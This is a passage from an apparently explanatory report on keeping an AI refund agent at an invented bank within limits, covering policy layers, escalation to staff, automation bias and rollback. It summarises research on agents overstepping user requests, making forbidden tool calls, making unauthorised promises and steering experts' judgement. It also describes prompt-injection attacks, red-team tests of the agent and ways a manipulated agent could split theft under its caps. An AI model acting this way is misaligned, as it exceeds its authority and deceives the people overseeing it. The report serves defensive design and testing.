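Aldridge and Krawciw suggest a severity scale for actions that have no price. A hospital might score cancelling a routine check-up as 1 and cancelling a cancer referral as 10, and set the agent's limit at 2.

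They would send an action above the ceiling to a person, but a breach of the cap would stop the agent from acting alone until somebody had reviewed the breach. Stopping the agent seems heavy-handed for the refund bank, since a busy hour could reach the cap even if nothing had gone wrong. The bank could instead hold the excess requests for staff and stop the agent only on stronger signs of trouble, such as a run of refunds just under £100.

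The hourly total must include the refund under consideration. If the layer counts only past payments, it will allow a £100 refund when the total stands at £7,499, and the agent will end the hour £99 over the £7,500 cap. The layer must also reserve each refund's amount before it checks the next request. Otherwise, if two £35 refunds arrive together and both checks read a total of £7,455, both refunds pass and the total rises to £7,525.

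Even with a correct ceiling and hourly cap, the agent could pay one customer too much. Five refunds of £90 would each be under the £100 ceiling, and their £450 total would be far below the hourly cap. The bank therefore also needs a cap per customer. If it allowed £100 per customer in any 30 days, the first refund would go through and the other four would go to staff. The cap would have to apply per person, not per account, because a customer with three accounts could otherwise collect three times the limit.

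How the bank measures an hour also matters. If the total resets at the start of each clock hour, the agent can pay out £7,500 between 10:50 and 10:59 and another £7,500 between 11:00 and 11:10, for a total of £15,000 in 20 minutes, without exceeding the cap in either clock hour. With a rolling hour, the layer adds a request at 11:01 to everything paid since 10:01 and holds it because the total would exceed the cap. There is room under the cap again only after 11:50, when the earliest payments drop out of the window.

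*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways that steps can each pass their own check but together break a limit. In one example, an insurer must refer an account to a manager if its past losses exceed $250,000. The software checks the account when the documents show losses of $210,000. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the insurer still issues an automatic quote. A refund agent could go wrong in the same way if the layer approved £95 and another program then added £8 of interest. Checking the final amount immediately before payment would prevent this.

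In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an account needs escalation if it has three or more material exceptions. The account starts with four, but earlier steps correct an address, remove a duplicate loss and classify a discrepancy as immaterial, so the final check counts only one. They want that check to recalculate the count from the original evidence. Their examples are constructed and don't establish how often such failures happen, but they show why it isn't enough for a bank to test each step separately.

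### Rules that software can read

A policy manual may tell staff to "take care with new payees", but software needs a precise condition. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a standard file format for such conditions. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, what it affects, the conditions, and whether to allow, deny or escalate the action. The file also specifies what to log, who owns the rules and how they may change. A validator rejects files with missing or inconsistent entries.

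One of Mavračić's examples is an agent that makes payments for a British retail bank. The table lists the agent's three published payment rules in plain words.

| Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device-trust score is at least 0.5, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most £2,000 and the customer has paid this payee before |
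| Escalate | Any of these: a risk score of 0.70 or more; £1,000 or more to a new payee; a device-trust score below 0.5; a location mismatch; a payee-screening score from 0.6 up to 0.8 |
| Deny | Any of these: no passed identity check; a sanctions match; an account flagged for moving criminal money; a failed tamper check |

These three rules leave gaps and can overlap. None of them applies to a low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee or £2,500 to a familiar one, while two apply to a payment with a failed identity check and a risk score of 0.8. Mavračić printed only some of the rules, so others may cover these cases, but a bank that copied just these three would have to decide what happens when no rule applies and which effect takes priority when several do. The safe default is to block or hold calls that match no rule.

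General policy languages already have answers to both questions. Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed, could express the refund limits like this (the rules are invented):

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"payRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amountPence > 0 &&
  context.amountPence <= 10000 &&
  context.lastHourPence + context.amountPence <= 750000
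};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"payRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.payoutAccountChangedThisWeek };
```

Cedar denies any request that no permit rule covers, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule. It returns only allow or deny, so the bank's own software would have to turn some denials into escalations. It also keeps no running totals, so the policy layer would have to total the last hour's payments and supply the figure. An error in that figure could lead Cedar to the wrong decision even if the rule were correct.

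Software can check the rules themselves when they are written in a formal language. *NOMOS* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model translated an agent's instructions into Cedar, and Cedar's analyser then looked for rules that conflicted or had no effect.

Two features of Policy Cards deserve caution. Mavračić describes gateways that sit between the agent and other systems and enforce the card, but also agents that read the card and enforce it themselves, which would leave the bank relying on the model again. The payments example also sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that end up violating the policy, which would be 17 violations a day for 1,700 refunds. If software checks a limit before every payment, the target should be zero, and any violation means that the rules are faulty or a payment bypassed them.

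### Experiments with prompted and enforced rules

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, compared putting policy limits in the prompt with enforcing them outside it. Their system, ToolGuard, uses a model to turn a written policy into code that runs before each tool call. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, they used the 22 in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They ran each task ten times and compared the final booking database with the correct one.

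With the policy only in the prompt, the agent succeeded in 45% of attempts and passed all ten attempts on 5 of the 22 tasks. Reminding the model of the policy before each action raised the number of tasks passed every time to 6 at best. Enforcing the policy in code raised that number to 11 and the success rate to 68.5%.

When the researchers repeated the whole policy document before each action, the checks raised warnings in 141 of the 220 attempts, compared with 100 for the enforced code. The reminders still failed because their warnings didn't block the agent's actions, and some were probably false alarms. The experiment covers one airline and 22 tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of how much enforcement helps.

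*LEANGUARD* reports a more recent test on τ²-bench with five of Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when they ran without the guard, and none with it. Task success did not change significantly when the guard explained its refusals. Zero forbidden calls is the expected result, because the guard applies the same policy that defines a forbidden call. The test therefore shows that the enforcement worked, but not whether the policy captured everything the company wanted. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so a bank's more capable model might well break fewer rules even without the guard.

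Enforcing limits outside the prompt also helps against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested rules on tool names and arguments, with everything else blocked by default. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Defences that worked through the prompt, such as telling the model to ignore all commands outside the user's task, did little on ASB.

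Most of these tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and better models resist more attacks on their own. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent. But 6.8% is still high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about three in four.

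*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) extended the idea beyond customer service. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. For example, when an agent tries to send money, a rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, and added only milliseconds of running time. The overhead may be slightly higher for a business with long policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that enforcing customer-service rules on τ²-bench changed average running time by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

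Turning a written policy into rules is harder than enforcing them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for robot-controlling agents caught 71% of the hazards. Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard's code with 61 tests they wrote by hand. The fully automatic version passed 75% on average across the tools, and 54% for the worst tool. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports a better result, with 16 model-written rules passing 32 of 33 tests. Generated tests don't solve the problem. *NOMOS* points out that ToolGuard repairs its code until it passes tests that a model also helped write, so passing gives assurance only about what those tests cover.

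A bank has few enough monetary limits to write them by hand. It can let a model draft rules for the rest of a long policy, as long as a person checks the draft against the policy. The reviewer should focus on finding missing rules, which Zwerdling and colleagues expect to be harder to spot than extra ones.

### Testing the policy layer

The bank can start by testing the policy layer without the model, sending tool calls straight to it. The table gives a minimum set of test cases for the refund agent. It assumes a hypothetical cap of £100 per customer in 30 days, and that each case passes every rule except the one under test.

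| Case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A refund of £99.99 | Pay |
| A refund of £100.00 | Pay |
| A refund of £100.01 | Hold for staff |
| £10.00 when the last hour's refunds total £7,490 | Pay |
| £10.01 when the last hour's refunds total £7,490 | Hold for staff |
| £10 at 11:01, after £7,500 between 10:50 and 10:59 | Hold for staff |
| £50 to a customer who received £90 yesterday | Hold for staff |
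| Two £35 refunds at once, when the hour's total is £7,455 | Pay one and hold the other |
| A refund of −£50 | Block |
| A £20 refund while the policy layer is switched off | No payment |

The last case checks that a fault in the layer stops payments instead of letting them all through. It also shows whether the agent has another route to the ledger. Shi and colleagues warn that when Progent runs as a separate relay between the agent and its tools, it can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools bypass the relay. The simplest safeguard is a ledger that accepts refund calls only from the policy layer.

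Next, the testers delete the £100 limit from the prompt and run the whole agent again. The agent will probably request more refunds above £100, but the layer should still hold all of them. If one goes through, the software does not reliably enforce the limit, and the bank has been relying partly on the prompt.

The bank should then assume that an attacker has taken full control of the model through text it read. A tester plays the attacker and can use the agent's credentials to send any call in any order. This test is stricter than planting hostile emails and checking whether the model obeys them, because it doesn't depend on finding wording that the model will obey. The bank should also plant the emails, since they test the path that a real attacker would use.

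*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the request but cannot alter the policy, the tool descriptions or the account data used in the check. A bank can't assume the account data is safe if its agent can also change payout details. After such a change, the new account would match the customer's record, pass the layer's check and receive a £90 refund. A hold on refunds to recently changed accounts, as in the Cedar example, would prevent this.

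The testers should also try to raise the ceiling, switch off a rule and restore an older version of the rules, first with the agent's credentials and then with those of a developer on its team. Every attempt should fail. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that people outside an agent's development team should set and review its ceiling, because the developers shouldn't have sole control of its financial authority.

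Rule changes need their own approval and version number even if the agent's code stays the same. Mavračić requires a new version and new approval for every change. Progent requires approval only if the new rules allow calls that the old ones did not, which it checks with a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas. It applies narrower rules at once. Only 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

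The refund bank could apply this distinction. A security officer who sees fraud under way should be able to cut the ceiling to £20 immediately, but raising it to £120 should need the full approval process. If a change both tightens and loosens the limits, for example by raising the ceiling but excluding business accounts, the bank should treat it as widening, because some customers could receive refunds that the old rules would have held.

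### Harm that fixed rules let through

Some rules need judgement. A bank may want to refund a fee when its website misled the customer, but no field in the ledger records whether it did. Rules about the conversation are also hard to encode. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an earlier system whose airline rules searched messages for words on a fixed list, so they could fail when customers phrased things differently. A check for "yes" would miss "go ahead" and wrongly accept "yes, but not until I've spoken to my wife".

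Fixed rules also depend on accurate inputs. If the model fills in the reason for a refund, a rule that allows refunds for duplicate fees checks only that the model wrote "duplicate fee". The layer should look for two matching charges in the ledger instead. In Mavračić's second example, an agent that advises on how urgently a patient needs care must escalate when its confidence score is below 0.8. If the score comes from the same model, an overconfident model will escalate too rarely. Even a mathematically proven rule depends on its inputs. *NOMOS* notes that one system verified its policy code in advance but still relied on a model to match the agent's data to the rule's inputs.

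An agent can also do harm without breaking any limit. A manipulated refund agent could send £99 to each of 75 accomplices in an hour and stay £75 under the cap. The limits would reduce the theft but not prevent it. Aldridge and Krawciw call rules engines necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal while staying within its limits. The bank also needs to look for patterns, such as many refunds of the same amount to new customers.

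A check on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent says or fails to do. The agent can promise a customer a £400 refund without calling the refund tool. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot, so such a promise may cost the invented bank money even though the layer would have blocked the payment. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard can't detect when an agent fails to make a call it should have made. The bank would have to find wrongly refused refunds by reviewing the cases that the agent closed without payment.

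Rules enforced in software can also hinder legitimate requests. In one τ²-bench task, the agent should have upgraded a basic-economy booking and then changed the flights. It tried to change the flights first, and the software refused, as the policy required. The customer was entitled to the final result, so a bank that counted only the violations it prevented would miss the harm caused by such refusals.

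### Using a model to check the agent

When rules need judgement, another model can check each proposed action. It can read the whole conversation, compare it with the written policy, and recognise that "go ahead" means yes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a checker called PolicyGuard that works roughly this way. Before a call that would change something, PolicyGuard works through a checklist for that tool and either passes the call or blocks it with advice on what to correct. PolicyGuide itself starts earlier, tracking which steps the agent still has to complete, because a check that runs only when the agent proposes an action finds skipped steps late.

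The case for using a second model to check conversations is strongest when there would otherwise be no check. Fixed rules can't establish whether a customer understood the terms she accepted, and staff can't read 1,700 conversations a day. A second model could read them all and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

However, the second model may fail for the same reasons as the first. It reads text that the customer wrote, so an attacker can try to mislead it too, and *AgentPolicyForge* includes a search for requests that a guard will wrongly approve. Shi and colleagues tested three models trained to detect prompt injection and found them ineffective on AgentDojo, where they raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. Detecting suspicious text is a different task from checking an action against a refund policy, but the result suggests that good performance on its developers' own data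 is not enough reason to trust a checker.

The bank can limit the damage by letting the second model only add restrictions. The model could hold a refund that the fixed rules allow, but not release one that they block. If an attacker fools it, the £100 ceiling and the caps still apply. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a similar division, with fixed rules for explicit restrictions and a model for ambiguous cases. The paper illustrates the idea but does not test it.

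Even a check that can only add restrictions can create extra work for staff. If the second model wrongly flagged 3% of the 1,700 refunds under the ceiling, staff would receive 51 unnecessary cases a day on top of the 300 that already go to them. Before relying on the model, the bank should test it on both valid refunds and planted violations, and measure how often it gets each wrong.

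## Escalation to staff who can decide

The policy layer can reliably hold a £140 refund, but the hold is useful only if the case reaches someone with the facts, authority and time to decide it. Otherwise the customer waits indefinitely, or someone clears the queue by approving everything in it.

### What an escalation consists of

The table sets out the parts of an escalation, with invented choices for the refund bank.

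| Part | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The refund is above £100 |
| Held action | The exact tool call for £140, which the ledger has not received |
| Recipient | The refunds team, whose members may approve up to £500 |
| Information shown | The customer's own words, the disputed charges, the agent's proposal and the rule that held it |
| Time limit | Two working hours |
| Decision | Approve, change the amount, refuse, or ask the customer a question |
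| If nobody answers | Alert the duty manager, tell the customer and keep holding the payment |

Banks can easily get the last row wrong. If a missed deadline released the payment, escalated payments would go through without review whenever staff were busy. But refusing by default would turn away customers with valid claims, so the case has to go to somebody else. In a hospital, even a hold can do harm, because a message about chest pain can't safely wait two hours for a reviewer.

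An approval should cover only the exact action the reviewer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen designed this way, with a fresh check if any detail changes after the review. Without that check, a reviewer could approve a payment of £140 to one account and the agent could send it to another.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners manage agents' permissions, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a reviewer who finds that the bank's charge was correct needs to close the claim, or the agent may propose £90 instead.

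The recipient also needs the authority to decide the case. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) advises banks to check that reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to step in, because naming a reviewer may not be enough. If the refunds team could approve refunds of only up to £100, every escalated case would have to be escalated again.

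### Approval and monitoring

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three human roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The refund bank would use all three, with staff approving refunds above £100, monitoring smaller ones as they go out, and reviewing error rates every month.

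Staff who must approve each payment can stop a wrong one before it happens, whereas monitoring usually only limits how many more follow. If a supervisor took five minutes to notice a fault and stop the refund agent, about 14 more refunds, worth roughly £500, would go out at the agent's average pace. The bank can probably accept that for small refunds it can reclaim, but not for actions it can't undo.

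People who work with agents tend to move from approving actions towards monitoring them as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with its models through other companies' software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

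Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many mistakes the users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also often undo a bad edit, so monitoring is safer for them than for a bank.

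### Choosing the triggers

A fixed threshold, such as the £100 ceiling, is the easiest trigger to enforce and test. But it depends only on the quantity it measures, so the bank needs other triggers too.

Triggers for unusual cases can catch some of what a threshold misses, such as a claim about a type of fee the agent has never handled. They also flag harmless novelty, such as all the early claims about an account the bank has just launched. And they miss common mistakes. If an agent misreads the same standard fee 200 times, each case will look ordinary.

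Signs of vulnerability are harder to define. Suppose a customer writes that her husband handled the money until he died, and she can't make sense of the charges. She is owed £35, which the agent could pay correctly in seconds, but she may also need help unrelated to the fee. The ledger doesn't record this, so a model has to detect it from her message. The bank should accept many needless escalations in such cases, because each takes a few minutes of staff time, while a missed one may leave somebody in difficulty.

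The agent should hand a customer over to a person the first time they ask. It has to recognise "can I ring someone?" and "I'm not discussing this with a computer" as the same request. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives customers a right to human intervention in certain decisions made solely by automated means. This right might cover a refused loan but would seldom cover a dispute over a £35 fee.

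Models can be confidently wrong, so an agent's own uncertainty is an imperfect trigger for escalation, although it looks like the most attractive one because it could bring only the doubtful cases to staff. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 5 that labelled what 120 software tools could do, such as deleting data or spending money. The classifier also gave a confidence score, and the system sent anything below 0.6 to a person.

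Only three of the 120 tools fell below that threshold. In a simulation where the user had banned one category of action, the classifier wrongly let through 14% of the tools in that category. Sending its low-confidence labels to a person reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that caused an unnecessary prompt or block from 4% to 7%. Labelling tools is a different task from judging refunds, and a different threshold would change the trade-off, but the result gives little support for relying on stated confidence.

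Yan also had the classifier label ten difficult tools ten times each. Five received different action labels across the runs, and some of these unstable labels had confidence above 0.6. A bank could likewise have the agent assess a claim several times and escalate it if the amounts differ. This would take more computing time and would still miss an error that the agent makes every time.

The Decoder reports that Claude Code paused to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. However, only 11% of its pauses were to get approval before acting, and the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice of approaches. An agent that asks useful questions may still fail to detect when it is about to make a mistake, so the bank should use its requests for help in addition to the other escalation triggers.

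### How many reviewers the bank needs

Staff at the invented bank must review all 300 of the day's requests above £100. Suppose the other triggers escalate 5% of the 1,700 smaller requests, which adds 85. At six minutes each, the 385 reviews take 38.5 hours. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can complete 60 reviews, so the bank needs seven reviewers, who can handle 420 a day.

The table shows what happens if the bank keeps seven reviewers and the workload grows.

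| Situation | Reviews a day | Hours of work | Reviewers needed | Cases left over each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 385 | 38.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Escalations of small refunds double to 10% | 470 | 47 | 8 | 50 |
| All requests double | 770 | 77 | 13 | 350 |

If all requests double, the queue reaches 1,750 cases after five days, which is more than four days' work for the whole team. By then, the team can no longer meet the two-hour time limit. If the bank instead forbade any backlog, reviewers would have about three minutes and 15 seconds per case rather than six minutes, and the bank's earlier tests of its oversight would no longer reflect the conditions reviewers work under.

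Even the planned workload leaves little slack. If one reviewer is ill, 25 cases remain at the end of the day. The cumulative cap can also send reviewers many cases at once. If a rush left 216 refunds held by the cap, they would add 21.6 hours of reviewing, which would take the full team about three hours even if nothing else arrived.

Inc. Russia reports that in an Anthropic study of its own staff, agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. The study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. Under that pressure, managers may raise escalation thresholds or switch off escalation triggers to shorten the queue, and either change would widen the agent's permissions.

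### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

People tend to rely too much on automated output, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it causes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A refund reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves a wrong amount from the agent, and an error of omission if she checks only the fields the software highlighted and misses a changed account number.

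*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on approving agents' actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

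Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was announcing an automated checker to replace most of those prompts. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the checker's resistance to prompt injection.

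People do better when they expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players knew it was a test, and about 34% of the commands were threats, yet over some 409,000 decisions in all, the average player missed a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The game and Anthropic's experiment used different people and commands, so the difference in their results doesn't measure how much the rarity of threats matters. But a refund reviewer's work is more like Anthropic's experiment, with an occasional bad proposal among many good ones.

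Yan's main study involved 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action approved these seven 40% of the time, and spent only about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% let it read private messages. Participants reported a high sense of control under every design Yan tested, including the one that blocked the fewest unwanted actions, so a bank can't establish that its reviewers are effective by asking them.

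Expertise only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' rate of correct assessments dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' rate dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

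Experts may not notice when an agent influences their judgement. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts each made four decisions with an agent's help. For each decision, the researchers had told the agent to favour one of two reasonable methods, chosen at random. The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time. When an analyst had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. Even so, 52% of those who answered a later questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

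Both methods in that experiment were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. Many disputed refunds are also judgement calls, and a reviewer who sees the agent's draft first will probably lean towards it. Rewards for accuracy may not help much. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five other experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which deliberately wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy to about a third of its level without AI. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

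### What reviewers see

Some bad approvals happen because the screen doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

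Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give approvers better information. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge six harmless and six harmful proposals. In one scenario, the user had asked an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent proposed sending a file that looked permitted and was built from the raw invoices.

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
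|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved fewer harmful proposals when they had more information, and most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful proposals. The study was small and exploratory, but its advice is easy to follow. For example, a refund screen should show "this would be the customer's third refund for the same fee" so that the reviewer doesn't have to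 find the other two in a log.

### Whether human review is a formality

The case against routine approval is strong, at least for coding agents. Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone proves little, but the planted commands show that people also approve dangerous ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval for every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from that conclusion, and Yan's independent results don't support it. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 54% when a model handled some actions for them and 40% when they set rules in advance.

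Others think that review works if trained staff see fewer cases and have time to examine them. The same Claude Code users who approved nearly every command rejected 39% of the agent's plans. This shows that people read some requests, although they may have rejected plans only because they wanted something different. *Trusting the Tool* notes that having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability, which suggests that an organisation can reduce it.

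On balance, the evidence favours fewer, better-prepared reviews over requiring approval for every action, although Yan's participants who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts and still approved more of the unwanted actions they were asked about. None of these experiments tested bank staff on a sample of an agent's refunds, so they don't show that trained, sampled review works well in a bank. The invented bank's reviewers have six minutes per case, far more time than any of the volunteers took. The bank can only find out whether that extra time helps a lot or just slows approval by testing its own staff.

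Sampling also can't replace approval where a single mistake matters. If staff recheck 50 of the small refunds each day after payment, they may discover that the agent misreads a certain fee, but too late to stop the other wrong payments. The bank should keep approval for large or irreversible actions and use sampling for the rest. In the sampled cases, reviewers should work out the right refund before they see what the agent paid. The 50 checks would take five hours a day, which raises the total to 43.5 hours and means hiring an eighth reviewer.

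### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which do not include refund agents. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, through measures built into the system or measures that the deployer can put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

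- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 calls for human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Monitoring may be enough for some uses, and a person does not have to approve every decision. The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

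Article 14's wording on automation bias is its weak point. A lender could nominally comply with a training slide, but Wauters's players knew that the agent might be dangerous and still missed a third of the threats. The article sets no minimum for how many bad recommendations a reviewer must catch. To show effective oversight, a lender would do better to present the results of planted tests than training attendance records.

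### Testing the escalation route

The bank should begin with planted cases, some that the agent must escalate and some that it should handle alone. The missed-escalation rate is the share of must-escalate cases that the agent fails to escalate, and the needless-escalation rate is the share of the other cases that it sends to staff. At 1,700 small requests a day, a needless-escalation rate of 4% could add 68 reviews, or nearly seven hours' work.

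Both rates need calculating separately for each trigger. Suppose the bank plants 180 refunds above £100 and 20 messages from vulnerable customers, and the agent escalates all the refunds but only eight of the messages. The overall missed rate is only 6%, but the rate for vulnerable customers is 60%.

To test routing, staff send cases ten minutes before closing, on a bank holiday, and while the usual recipient is on leave. They record who received each case, how long the answer took, and whether the payment stayed on hold. They should also leave some cases unanswered to see whether the duty manager gets an alert and the customer gets a message. An email to an unattended inbox doesn't count as an escalation, even if the software records a successful delivery.

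The bank can test the reviewers by slipping bad proposals into their normal queue. It might plant two a day among the 385, so that errors remain rare, and block those payments at the ledger in case somebody approves them. The planted errors should be plausible, such as a refund for a fee the bank had already waived. Staff should know that the bank does this, but not which cases are planted. Some should come late in the shift and some during a simulated rush, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports conflicting research on how time pressure affects automation bias.

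*Stuck on Suggestions* also describes a way to isolate the agent's influence, by counting how often reviewers abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong output from the system. The bank can have reviewers write down their own answers to a sample of cases, then show them the agent's proposals and record any changes. This takes longer than planting errors, but it distinguishes a reviewer who defers to the agent from one who doesn't know the refund rules.

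The bank must repeat these tests because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. The bank also needs to keep the test results, which may take discipline. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of people who work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

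Finally, the bank has to combine the results for triggers and reviewers. In the earlier illustration, 34 of the agent's 1,700 small refunds are wrong each day. If the triggers escalate 20 of those and reviewers reject nine in ten, 18 errors are stopped and 16 reach customers. If the reviewers are no better than Anthropic's testers, they stop about three and 31 reach customers, even though the triggers escalate the same 20.

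## Reversing what the agent has done

Some wrong refunds will get past both the policy layer and the reviewers, and the bank needs to know how many of them it can correct. Suppose the bank releases a new version of the agent at 9:00 that treats two monthly fees in the same calendar month, such as one on the 1st and one on the 31st, as a duplicate charge. The ledger shows two equal fees, so the policy layer allows the refunds. By 11:00 the agent has paid 100 wrong refunds of £35 each, £3,500 in all. It has also refused 20 valid claims.

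### Three jobs called rollback

At 11:00 the bank can restore the previous version of the agent or withdraw its permission to pay. People use "rollback" to mean this, undoing the agent's effects (getting the £3,500 back), and sometimes putting things right for customers, which here includes paying the 20 people with valid claims.

Restoring the previous version changes only how the agent handles future requests. The 100 customers keep their wrong refunds and the other 20 still have nothing. Recovering the £3,500 doesn't help those 20 and may harm some of the 100. A customer who has spent her £35 in good faith could go overdrawn when the bank takes it back.

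*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that revert what an agent has stored and systems that compensate for a half-finished task. Mechanisms that undo a completed action outside the agent's own system, such as a payment, were rarer still. A bank that buys an agent with a "rollback" feature should therefore find out what the feature restores.

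Restoring an agent can add to the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies, mostly preprints, in which a restored agent could repeat actions that had already taken effect, because nothing had recorded them. If the bank restored the agent's 9:00 work queue along with the old version, the agent could try to pay the morning's correct refunds again. The policy layer should block these repeat payments if it checks the ledger for earlier refunds of the same charge. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. But it treats calls to outside services as irreversible, as Li points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026).

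### Reversible, compensable or neither

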